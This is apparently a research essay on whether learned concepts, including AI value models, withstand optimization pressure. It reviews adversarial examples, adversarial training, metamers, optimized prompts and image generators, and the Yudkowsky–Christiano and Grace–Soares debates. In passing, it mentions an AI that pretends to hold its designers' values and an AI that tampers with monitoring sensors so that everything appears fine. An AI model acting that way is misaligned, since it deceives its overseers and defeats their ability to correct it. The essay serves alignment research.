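Overlaps between classes in the network's last layer predict the form of an attack well when that layer is narrow. But widening the layer removed most of the overlap without making the network more robust. About 20% of its correct answers survived the attack when the layer had two dimensions, and about 15% when it had ten. This overlap therefore can't be the main reason these networks are fragile. Attacks may exploit overlaps between unnamed features in earlier layers, or some other weakness.

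Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. An attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and the researchers expect superposition to matter most in networks short of capacity. A network can lack capacity even without a narrow layer. When they increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions a network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

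### Between a bug and a feature

Superposition may also explain the mislabelled-image experiment, in which a new network trained on altered images of dogs labelled "cat" learned to recognize real cats. Gorton and Lewis propose that the alterations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", and that the new network learns something true about cats from them.

They did not test this, and it works only if enough of the features that an attack raises actually occur with cats. If the attack raised "cat" through wheels and tree bark, the new network would learn that wheels indicate cats, which wouldn't help with real photographs. In the vision transformers, similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie close together. In the artificial task, however, features that often occurred together ended up with little overlap, so an attack would have to work mostly through unrelated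 features.

On this account, adversarial examples are something between bugs and features. Each feature that the attack raises is useful for recognizing something, but it affects "cat" only because of how the network stores the two. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation requires faint patterns in the data that predict "cat", and this one does not. The same feature could be harmless in one network, where it lies at right angles to "cat", and exploitable in another, where it does not. Every network trained on the same data will have similar errors if the data determine how the features are arranged. If the arrangement is left to chance, the errors will rarely transfer between networks, like Nakkiran's bugs.

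### A concept of value in a crowded network

Superposition also occurs outside image models, which makes premise 3, the analogy between image concepts and a concept of value, more plausible. A language model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. If "good outcome" is one of them, unrelated concepts may overlap with it. A search could then find a plan that scores well because it combines many irrelevant details in a way that ordinary plans almost never would.

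This is an inference, since neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues tested a concept of value. Text may also be harder to exploit than images. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one step, but adding a word changes many features at once, some of them by a lot, so it may be hard to find words that raise 200 chosen features by 0.05 each without changing the others.

Larger models have more dimensions, but Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist because these models also represent more concepts. The transfer results suggest that comparing scores from several value models would reveal inflated ones if the models arranged their concepts differently, but not if the training data led them all to the same arrangement.

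### Text optimized against directions inside language models

Several groups have searched for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) did this in *Fluent dreaming for language models* by optimizing prompts of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the open model Pythia-12B. They used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and kept the replacements that worked best.

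One neuron in the study responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search found misspellings and odd combinations, such as "ie for example", that activated the neuron more than anything in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The strongest prompts still contained phrases that introduce examples. Unrelated text also activated the neuron, but only up to about half the highest level.

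Thompson and colleagues then optimized prompts for random directions in the model's activations, which need not correspond to any human concept. The optimized prompts again produced stronger activation than anything in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. This advantage disappeared when the prompts had to be about as predictable as ordinary text. At least for this search, the extra activation came from gibberish, so a generative prior, which keeps a search among realistic inputs, would have removed it.

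Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested whether people can recognize the concept in such prompts. They optimized ten-token prompts to activate directions that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Three raters, one of them an author, scored how clearly each prompt showed the pattern that its direction normally responds to. Even when the search did not favor readable text, prompts with higher activation tended to show the pattern more clearly (a correlation of 0.645). Nearly all the prompts that activated a direction more strongly than any example from ordinary text showed a recognizable pattern. Penalizing unnatural text did not make the patterns clearer.

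These results count against the pessimistic inference, because strong optimization mostly led toward the concept. Cardoso and colleagues expect interference to matter more at lower activations. But sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions that each respond to one thing, and ten tokens leave little room for hundreds of small contributions. A prompt can also contain the right pattern without being a good instance of the concept, as "ie for example" shows, and a plan could similarly be full of words about kindness but still be bad.

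A direct test would be to find a language model's internal direction for good outcomes, optimize descriptions of outcomes to score highly along it, and ask people to judge the highest-scoring ones. *The Pain Axis* (2026) instead adds a pain-like direction to a model's activations and tests whether the model will give up something valuable to press a button that removes it. Because this changes the activations directly, it doesn't show whether any text could have the same effect.

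The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) comes closer, although it optimizes inputs against a model's choices between two options rather than against an internal direction. As Gioino (2026) describes in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, the image search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels thousands of times. People see only noise in the finished images, but models describe kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. The images also made the models' self-reports and the tone of their answers more positive, although the search had used only their choices.

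If the concept is "pleasant picture", these images fail in the strict sense, because the models strongly prefer something that people see as noise. But people also like kittens and laughing babies, so the models' preferences may be quite human. The problem may be how the models process images, as one reader suggested to Krueger.

The optimized text avoids that problem, and people can understand why it scored well. One example lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. People would also call these things good, but the models rated such text far too highly, choosing it over saving a human life in contrived settings. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that such expressions might belong to a character the model is playing. If so, the choice may reflect the model's prediction of what an assistant would say more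 than what the model would do with a life at stake.

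## Networks trained against attack, and tests on human viewers

Most of the networks in these experiments learned only from natural images. Adversarial training instead trains a network to correctly classify images that an attack has altered. If this makes the learned concept match the human one, fooling images reveal a fault in ordinary training that the designers of a value model could avoid by training differently. Researchers have tested how closely the two concepts match, partly by showing people the images that fool adversarially trained networks.

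### Training on the worst nearby image

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as two nested optimization problems:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label and θ stands for the network's weights. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the change δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most. The outer problem, training, is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget could fool the network.

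Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, they let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attack starts from a random point within that range, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. It then resets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The attack takes seven of these steps, computing a new gradient each time.

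For example, a pixel whose value is originally 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and increasing the value keeps raising the loss, the attack moves it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

After the seven steps, training changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. Danskin's theorem shows that for smooth functions this also lowers the worst-case loss. Networks aren't perfectly smooth, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

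The method works only if PGD finds changes nearly as harmful as the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches found very different changes, but the resulting losses were almost equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they couldn't rule out rare, more harmful changes that such attacks would miss.

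The number of steps made a great difference. These are the accuracies of one network design on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of training:

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training against one-step attacks protected the network only from those attacks. The network even classified the attacked images better than unaltered ones, because a single step changes images in a narrow range of ways that a network can learn to recognize. Retraining on fooling images can fail in the same way.

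Robustness also required a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small digit networks with PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the digits with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, making the network ten times as wide raised accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% without an attack and from 43.7% to 45.8% under the 20-step attack. A robust network needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate all the altered versions that surround each training image, as well as the images themselves.

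### What attacks on robust networks look like

On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues let attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Its accuracy fell sharply when attacks could change pixels by more than 0.3.

The network's first layer suggests a reason. Only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and each output zero for pixels below a certain brightness. An attack that brightens a black pixel therefore has no effect on the rest of the network unless the pixel reaches that threshold. This is a good defence for images of digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but it has little to do with what distinguishes a 7 from other digits.

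The network also resisted a kind of attack that wasn't used in its training. This attack limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each pixel. The network stayed fairly accurate up to a distance of about 4, where the successful changes were large enough to mislead people too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes some that delete part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or remove the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Some of the altered digits also contain specks that mean nothing to people, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might find changes that make less sense to people.

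Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same property to generate pictures. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then searched for

x = argmin L(x′, y), over all x′ within a distance ε of x₀.

The starting image x₀ is a random blur with the average colours and layout of category y. Lowering the loss for y raises the network's confidence in that category. This search produced varied, recognizable pictures on the robust network, whereas it usually produces noise on an ordinary one. The same method turned rough sketches into realistic animals and filled in missing parts of photographs.

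This robust network classified only 45% of photographs correctly. AlexNet got 57% right, yet similar searches against it produced static and abstract patterns. The accuracy of a learned concept on natural data is therefore a poor predictor of what a search will find when it optimizes for that concept. This supports premise 3, because it means the failures on images depend on the training method and are not a fixed property of learned concepts.

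The pictures still had flaws that a second network's scores did not reflect. Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score, which measures the quality and variety of generated images from another network's confidence. Their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. But their pictures did worse than BigGAN's on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so the scoring network was probably overconfident about them.

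Adversarial training also doesn't ensure that a network relies on the right visible features. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and found that it seemed to rely on the background instead of the animals. A small change to an image can't turn a meadow into a savannah, so adversarial training doesn't train a network to ignore the difference. A value model could likewise learn to reward a large, obvious property that good plans tend to have but that doesn't make them good.

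### Attacks that also change people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether attacks on robust networks would also work on people. They used images of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and measured changes by Euclidean distance. Two ImageNet photographs of this size are typically about 130 apart, and the maximum distance is 388. Random changes of up to 30 don't affect how people classify a picture. A change of 30 spread evenly across the image moves each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. People can see this change, but the altered picture is still far closer to the original than to most other photographs.

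Gaziv and colleagues attacked four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

When the attack used a budget of 30 against the network trained at 3, people chose the original category about 10% of the time. In a second test, the attack targeted a particular category, for instance by altering a dog to look like a bird. People chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks on the ordinary network did not make people more likely to choose the target, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same distance.

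The starting picture made only a moderate difference. People chose the target category 51% of the time when the attack started from photographs of the same animals from other sources, 55% when it started from arbitrary internet photographs, and 70% when it started from random noise. Follow-up tests of whether an attack changed people's answers gave similar results for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds.

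Many of these images therefore don't count as adversarial examples. The learned concept and the human concept had moved together, even well beyond the training budget. The network was trained on changes of up to 3, and the attacks went up to 30. This is stronger evidence of a shared concept than the digit network offers, because that network's accuracy collapsed just past its budget.

People still typically needed about twice as large a change as a separately trained robust network before their answers shifted to the same degree, so many images with changes between those two sizes would fool the network but not people. The experiment also offered no "none of these" option, so someone who chose "bird" may have thought only that the picture looked more like a bird than like the other eight animals. Gaziv and colleagues note that pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories,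 even though people chose the target category more often for these pictures than for altered photographs.

### Inputs that match inside a network but not for people

A network can also fail by treating very different images as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used model metamers to look for this failure. A model metamer is a noise image adjusted until it produces nearly the same activity at one stage of a network as a photograph does. Later stages use only what earlier ones pass on, so the network has to give both images the same label. If people and the network ignore the same differences between images, people should also recognize the metamer as the kind of object in the photograph.

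People choosing among 16 categories recognized metamers from the first stages of ten image networks with ordinary training well, but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which look like noise. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave the same result, so the problem isn't limited to images. It also occurred in networks trained without labels.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognizable to people for every image network that Feather and colleagues tried. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not. People still recognized metamers from the late stages of the adversarially trained networks less well than natural images. They also chose from only 16 options, and with so few, people can often choose correctly even when a picture is badly distorted.

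Further gains in robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks made robust by changes to their design. The two networks resisted attacks equally well, but one produced much more recognizable metamers. A developer who measures only resistance to small changes could miss this difference.

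The results of Gaziv and colleagues and of Feather and colleagues are compatible because they concern different errors. Adversarial training penalizes a network for changing its answer when an image changes slightly, but not directly for giving the same answer to a photograph and a very different noise image. A search that stays near a photograph mainly finds errors of the first kind, while a search over all images can find both.

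Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran such a wide search against 18 networks, most of them adversarially trained. Starting from random noise, they used gradient ascent until a network was more than 90% confident in a chosen CIFAR-10 category. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

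Each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. It is about 10 for natural pictures of one category, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network's high-confidence images, and still about 250 for those of the most robust networks.

Volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a category than people would. The figure for ordinary networks is partly a result of the search method, which starts from noise that already varies in every direction and stops after changing it only slightly. It still follows that a high-confidence image lies close to almost any noise image.

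A network that classified 43% of attacked test pictures correctly produced no recognizable images. The most robust network illustrated, at 71%, produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, but most of its categories still gave noise. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the real pictures they classify correctly, so noise with a confidence of 90% outscores those pictures. This is failure under optimization in the strict sense. Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable pictures from a robust network partly because they started from a blur that already resembled the category. An AI searching for outcomes might not start so close to a good one.

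Feather and colleagues found that when other networks recognized a metamer, people usually did too. Many of the metamers that people can't recognize therefore reflect peculiarities of a single network, and designers could detect this kind of failure by testing the metamers on a second network.

### How far robustness has come

Researchers have spent years trying to improve on Mądry and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record for accuracy under attack from 71.07% to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They measured it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. Their network classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it lost much less ordinary accuracy than the 2017 network. Its training data included 300 million pictures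 from a generative model, because the 50,000 real ones were far too few.

To see how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. For perfectly realistic artificial data, they fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and its data grow, but E remains. The fitted values imply that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The record network took a little over 10²¹. This estimate extends the fitted curve far beyond the experiments, and better training methods could lower it.

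The predicted limit of 90% may come partly from the test itself. The record network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these to three people, who got about 64% of them right on average. GPT-4 got 44% right. If people also recognized all the pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

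Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed their original category. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had created a clear picture of something else. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. All three viewers belonged to the research team, so these figures are rough. The attacks targeted the network, so 96.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them.

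The record has hardly improved since. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust networks there for the same budget, the newest from 2024. A leaderboard can miss networks nobody has submitted, but there is no sign of a solution. On tiny pictures in ten categories, the leading network still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and people can recognize most of the images it gets wrong.

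### The 2018 disagreement about squiggles

These results can help judge predictions that Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made in 2018. Christiano's research agenda depended on training machine-learning systems to behave reliably. Commenting on a summary of it, Yudkowsky called the difficulty of robust machine learning one of their two critical disagreements. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes the exchange.

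Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", places where the learned function departs from the intended one. Inputs there would look typical of the training data but get the wrong answer. He predicted that when people tried to build general AI, competitive methods would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also claimed that no physically possible amount of computing power could remove them on its own.

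Christiano replied that classifying every slightly changed image correctly probably takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Yudkowsky's forecast about timing has held up so far. Several companies are now trying to build general AI, and the attacks by Jia and colleagues misled each commercial model they tested more than half the time. The companies may not have put much effort into resisting altered images, so these results are weak evidence about what they could achieve. The CIFAR-10 record is better evidence, since researchers have worked directly on that problem for years.

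Christiano's prediction about what is possible in principle also looks reasonable. Larger networks and more data have steadily improved robustness, and the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts human-level accuracy under attack with a finite, though impractical, amount of computing. That amount is physically possible, so if the formula is right, Yudkowsky's claim about computing power was too strong, at least for this test. But the formula assumes perfectly realistic training data, which computing power alone may not provide, and nobody can check a forecast that needs up to a billion times the computing used so far.

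The two predictions also concern different searches. Christiano referred to small changes to natural images, while Yudkowsky worried about anything a powerful intelligence could find. The noise images of Salvatore and colleagues show that robustness to the first search doesn't guarantee robustness to the second. They aren't quite the squiggles Yudkowsky described, because they don't look like typical training images, but nothing would steer a search over all possible images away from them.

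### Whether the method could work for values

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis reads the evidence as mildly favourable to Christiano. Davis takes the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing, can remove them. Davis points out that a computer can find images with a high loss, but people have to judge whether those images still look the same, and so whether they are adversarial examples. On this view, a classifier is robust when any change to an image that changes the classifier's answer also changes a person's.

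This reading relies heavily on evidence from searches that start from a photograph or stay within a modest distance of their starting point. The metamers and the later noise images make it less convincing for wide searches.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, replied to Davis in a comment on the essay that he suspects adversarial training treats symptoms rather than the cause, by making a network rely less on certain features. Some evidence counts against this. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable even though it doesn't target them, and in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment the agreement with people extended to ten times the training budget.

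Another reader told Dai that larger networks rely less on fine detail. The vision transformer ViT-22B classified objects by shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. Dai suspected that researchers had deliberately worked to close this gap, so size alone might not explain the result. A preference for shape also doesn't solve the whole problem. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on images with misleading textures, which makes them rely more on shape, and found their metamers no easier to recognize.

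Dai's other objections are about applying the method to values. Adversarial training needs a description of the attacks it should prevent. For images, researchers limit how much an attack may change the image and search for attacks within that limit. Dai sees no obvious limit to set for a superintelligent AI that is optimizing the world, because such an AI might bring about almost any situation. The digit network collapsed just past its chosen limit of 0.3, and developers who trained Go programs against known attacks have found that new ones still work. A real AI can't bring about every describable situation, so some limit exists, but its designers would have to know roughly where it lies.

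The method also needs correct labels for the altered inputs. Dai doubts that designers could assume, as image researchers do, that a small change leaves the correct label the same. This assumption already fails for some images. The 727 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues rejected were all within the standard budget, and preliminary results suggest that attacks during training produce such pictures too. In those cases, adversarial training teaches the network to label a picture as a horse, for example, when people no longer see a horse in it.

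Designers could instead ask people to judge each new situation that the search finds. Dai objects that this would be slow and expensive because current methods need many examples. Dai also cites Gaziv and colleagues' experiment as evidence that human judgement may have adversarial examples too. The comparison is imperfect, since people in the experiment saw a picture for a fifth of a second and couldn't look again, whereas people evaluating a plan can take weeks and consult others. But Bartoldson and colleagues note that people may fail to identify the original category of adversarial images even with more time.

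With pictures, it hardly matters whether such an answer counts as a mistake, because if an altered picture of a dog looks like a bird to everyone, "bird" is a fair description of it. But a plan altered until everyone approves of it may still have terrible consequences. A value model that matched people's judgements perfectly would also rate it highly, and adversarial training against those judgements would not reveal the error. Dai therefore thinks designers may first have to understand how people reason about philosophical questions, including what is good, and then use that understanding to find and correct the errors in human judgement.

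## The dispute over the most face-like image

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used image networks to argue for optimism about AI learning human values. Networks can generate human faces without leaving out anything important, such as the nose, so perhaps they could also learn human values without leaving out anything vital. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Grace was describing networks that produce typical faces, while Soares was asking about a search for the image that a network scores as most face-like.

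### Faces with noses

Grace was answering Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that value is fragile. In his example, an AI whose designers left boredom out of its values might prefer a future that repeats one otherwise perfect moment. Grace replied that this shows only what happens when a whole component is missing, and is little evidence about the small errors she expects from a network trained on many examples.

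Faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense too, since a face without a nose immediately looks wrong, but networks rarely make that mistake. Grace showed eight unselected pictures from a website that generates faces of people who don't exist. She reported that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning.

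She calls the distance between an AI's values and human values *d*, and argues that it need not be zero, because people's values also differ from one another. More training data should reduce *d*. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its designers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

Whether a small *d* is safe depends on how one measures it. Suppose *d* is the largest error that the learned concept V̂ makes on any input. Let x* be the input with the highest learned score and x° the one that is truly best. Then

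V(x*) ≥ V̂(x*) − d ≥ V̂(x°) − d ≥ V(x°) − 2d.

If *d* is 3 points on a 100-point scale, even an unlimited search ends at most 6 points below the best outcome. But training and testing measure the average error on natural data. A value model could be off by 3 points on average and still give 100 to an outcome worth nothing, and a search for high scores would favor that outcome. One reply to Grace gives the example of an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything appears fine.

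### What a face generator does

The website Grace used made its faces with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator tries to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. After training, the website needs only the generator. The website gives it new random numbers for each face and never searches for the picture with the highest score.

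In the online comments on the essay, several readers defended Grace on these grounds. One suggested defining the "most face-like" image as the one a generator makes from its most probable random numbers. These numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The reader reported that one well-known GAN produces a normal face from this list.

A critic answered that this is the wrong maximum for an AI that is trying to achieve something. Someone who wants an excellent essay is looking for the best one, not the most probable one, which for a language model might be a single word. To find it, they need a measure of quality that stays accurate when a search maximizes it. The critic argued that such a measure is much harder to learn than a distribution of typical examples, because a scorer has to be right about every picture that a search can reach, while a generator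 has to get only its own pictures right.

The discriminator is the part of a GAN that resembles such a scorer. Another commenter predicted that its highest-scoring image would look strange, and that the generator would also start to make strange images if it kept training after the discriminator had stopped. The commenter had not tested either prediction.

Grace's most persistent defender called Soares's reply confused, because modern image generators don't maximize a face score and people would do so only if they wanted something horrifying. A critic replied that people avoid this method because they know it would fail, which was Soares's point. The two sides largely agreed about images but disagreed about premise 4, which concerns whether an AI that makes plans would be more like the generator or like a search against the discriminator.

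Another reader thought both sides had missed Grace's claim, which was only that learned models don't leave out anything important, not that a face scorer would withstand a powerful search. The reader also doubted that alignment requires a scorer that no adversary could fool. Read this way, the face generators are good evidence against the old worry that something as complicated as human values would be too hard to learn, but they don't address premise 2, that a search would find the remaining errors. Others said the difficulty of learning values had never been the main worry, since they expected a powerful AI to know what people value and not to care.

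### Rare errors and plans that only look good

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez, who both follow the debate about AI risk, discussed the essay in a recorded conversation. Erdil agreed that the faces look right but wouldn't trust the network's learned concept of a face enough to let a powerful optimizer act on it. He recalled a talk about the same problem with proteins. Researchers can train a classifier to predict some property of a protein and search for the structure with the highest predicted value, but the search returns garbage. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests the failure isn't limited to images.

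Erdil also guessed that a million faces from the website would include one or two very unrealistic ones. A bad face harms nobody and developers can use it to improve the network, but a powerful AI's first serious mistake might be impossible to correct, so a low average error does not limit the damage.

Fernandez was less troubled by rare errors. He had expected a superintelligent AI to aim for a worthless future about 70% of the time, so one mistake in a million would be a great improvement. Erdil replied that many AIs would make many decisions. If each decision had an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million decisions would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Even this calculation assumes that decisions are random samples, but a search for high scores does not pick its results at random.

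Fernandez's own objection to the analogy was that people judge faces almost perfectly but not plans, a weakness that also worries Dai. Human feedback can therefore correct a missing nose in a generated face but not an error that people share. Fernandez concluded that Grace's argument moves the difficulty from the complexity of human values to getting an AI to reveal what it knows about plans that people can't judge.

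This is a more serious problem for Grace than rare errors, because better learning would not solve it. But it has little to do with fooling images, which people recognize as nonsense at once.

### Searching inside an image generator

Several groups have tried something close to what Soares asked for, by maximizing a network's score for a category while restricting the images the search could reach. Unrestricted searches against ordinary classifiers mostly produce static and abstract patterns. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) restricted the search to images that a generator could produce. Three members of the team had worked on the earlier fooling images.

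Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activity in a late layer of CaffeNet, the close relative of AlexNet. During its training, a discriminator had pushed it to make the results look real. The search then left both networks unchanged and adjusted only the generator's input, a list of numbers called a code:

y* = argmax [ S_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here G(y) is the picture the generator produces from code y, and S_c is the classifier's logit for category c. The last term is a small penalty on large codes, with λ = 0.005. The search computed how each pixel affected the logit and how each number in the code affected the pixels. It also kept every number in the code within a range based on real photographs.

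The resulting pictures look almost real and show whole objects in plausible surroundings, such as a lawn mower on grass. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned a great deal about the overall structure of objects, contrary to what the fooling images had suggested. The grass also shows that the network's concept of a lawn mower includes some of a mower's usual surroundings.

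They argue that this structure comes from the classifier, not the generator. But the generator also matters. When they used it to make pictures for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's, the pictures were worse, although the greater depth of those networks might also explain this. Generators that worked from codes in earlier layers often produced repeated fragments instead of whole objects. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its target and how recognizable it was. Limiting the search to pictures the generator could produce therefore did more than the activation score to keep them recognizable.

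The method did poorly when it generated faces of people and other animals for units inside the network that respond to them. This is the closest any of these experiments came to Soares's challenge, but it is a weak test because those units were never trained to score faces, and the generator may have been bad at drawing them.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes how to steer this process with a classifier that has learned to label noisy pictures. At each of 250 steps, the classifier's gradient shifts the unfinished picture towards a chosen category y. A number s, the guidance scale, sets the strength of the shift. In theory, the process draws each image x with a probability proportional to

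p(x) · P(y|x)^s,

where p(x) is how likely the image is according to the diffusion model and P(y|x) is the classifier's confidence in the category.

The formula shows how a generative prior keeps fooling images out and when it would stop working. Suppose the classifier is 99% confident that a patch of static is a corgi and 50% confident about a realistic picture of one, but the diffusion model assigns the static a probability 10³⁰ times lower. At a scale of 1, the classifier raises the static's relative probability by a factor of only 1.98. At a scale of 10, the factor is 1.98¹⁰, or about 930, still far too small to offset the difference. At a scale of about 101, it would reach 10³⁰, and the static would be as likely as the realistic picture.

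The researchers first tried a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without category labels. At a scale of 1, the classifier's confidence that the finished pictures belonged to the chosen category was around 50%, but the pictures didn't look like that category. At a scale of 10, the confidence was nearly 100%, and the pictures for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" were much more convincing. Over this range, more search pressure made the pictures more recognizable.

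The distance measure in the table below is the difference between the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones. Recall measures variety as the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | Distance from real pictures | Precision | Recall |
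|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | None | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance made individual pictures more realistic but reduced their variety. For the model trained with labels, increasing the scale from 1 to 10 also made the collection as a whole less like real photographs. More of the pictures were of the kinds that the classifier favored most, though they didn't turn into noise. All three measures depend on what another network detects in the pictures, so they could miss errors that the two networks share.

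*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) gets a similar effect without a separate classifier by exaggerating the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without the category label. This also improves quality but reduces variety. With strong guidance, the pictures reached an Inception Score of 421, above the 332 that Santurkar and colleagues reported for real photographs in a different test. The guided pictures may therefore look more typical of their categories than real photographs do.

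### A restriction that knows nothing about objects

Generators and diffusion models learn from photographs, so they could be supplying the corgi themselves. The experiment by Fort and Whitaker, which produced volcanoes by optimizing layers at many resolutions against CLIP, avoids this problem because it uses no trained generator. The only restriction is how the layers combine into a picture:

picture = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all layers, each enlarged to 224 × 224)

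The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The coarsest layer has a single value per colour, which brightens or darkens the whole picture, while the finest has one for every pixel.

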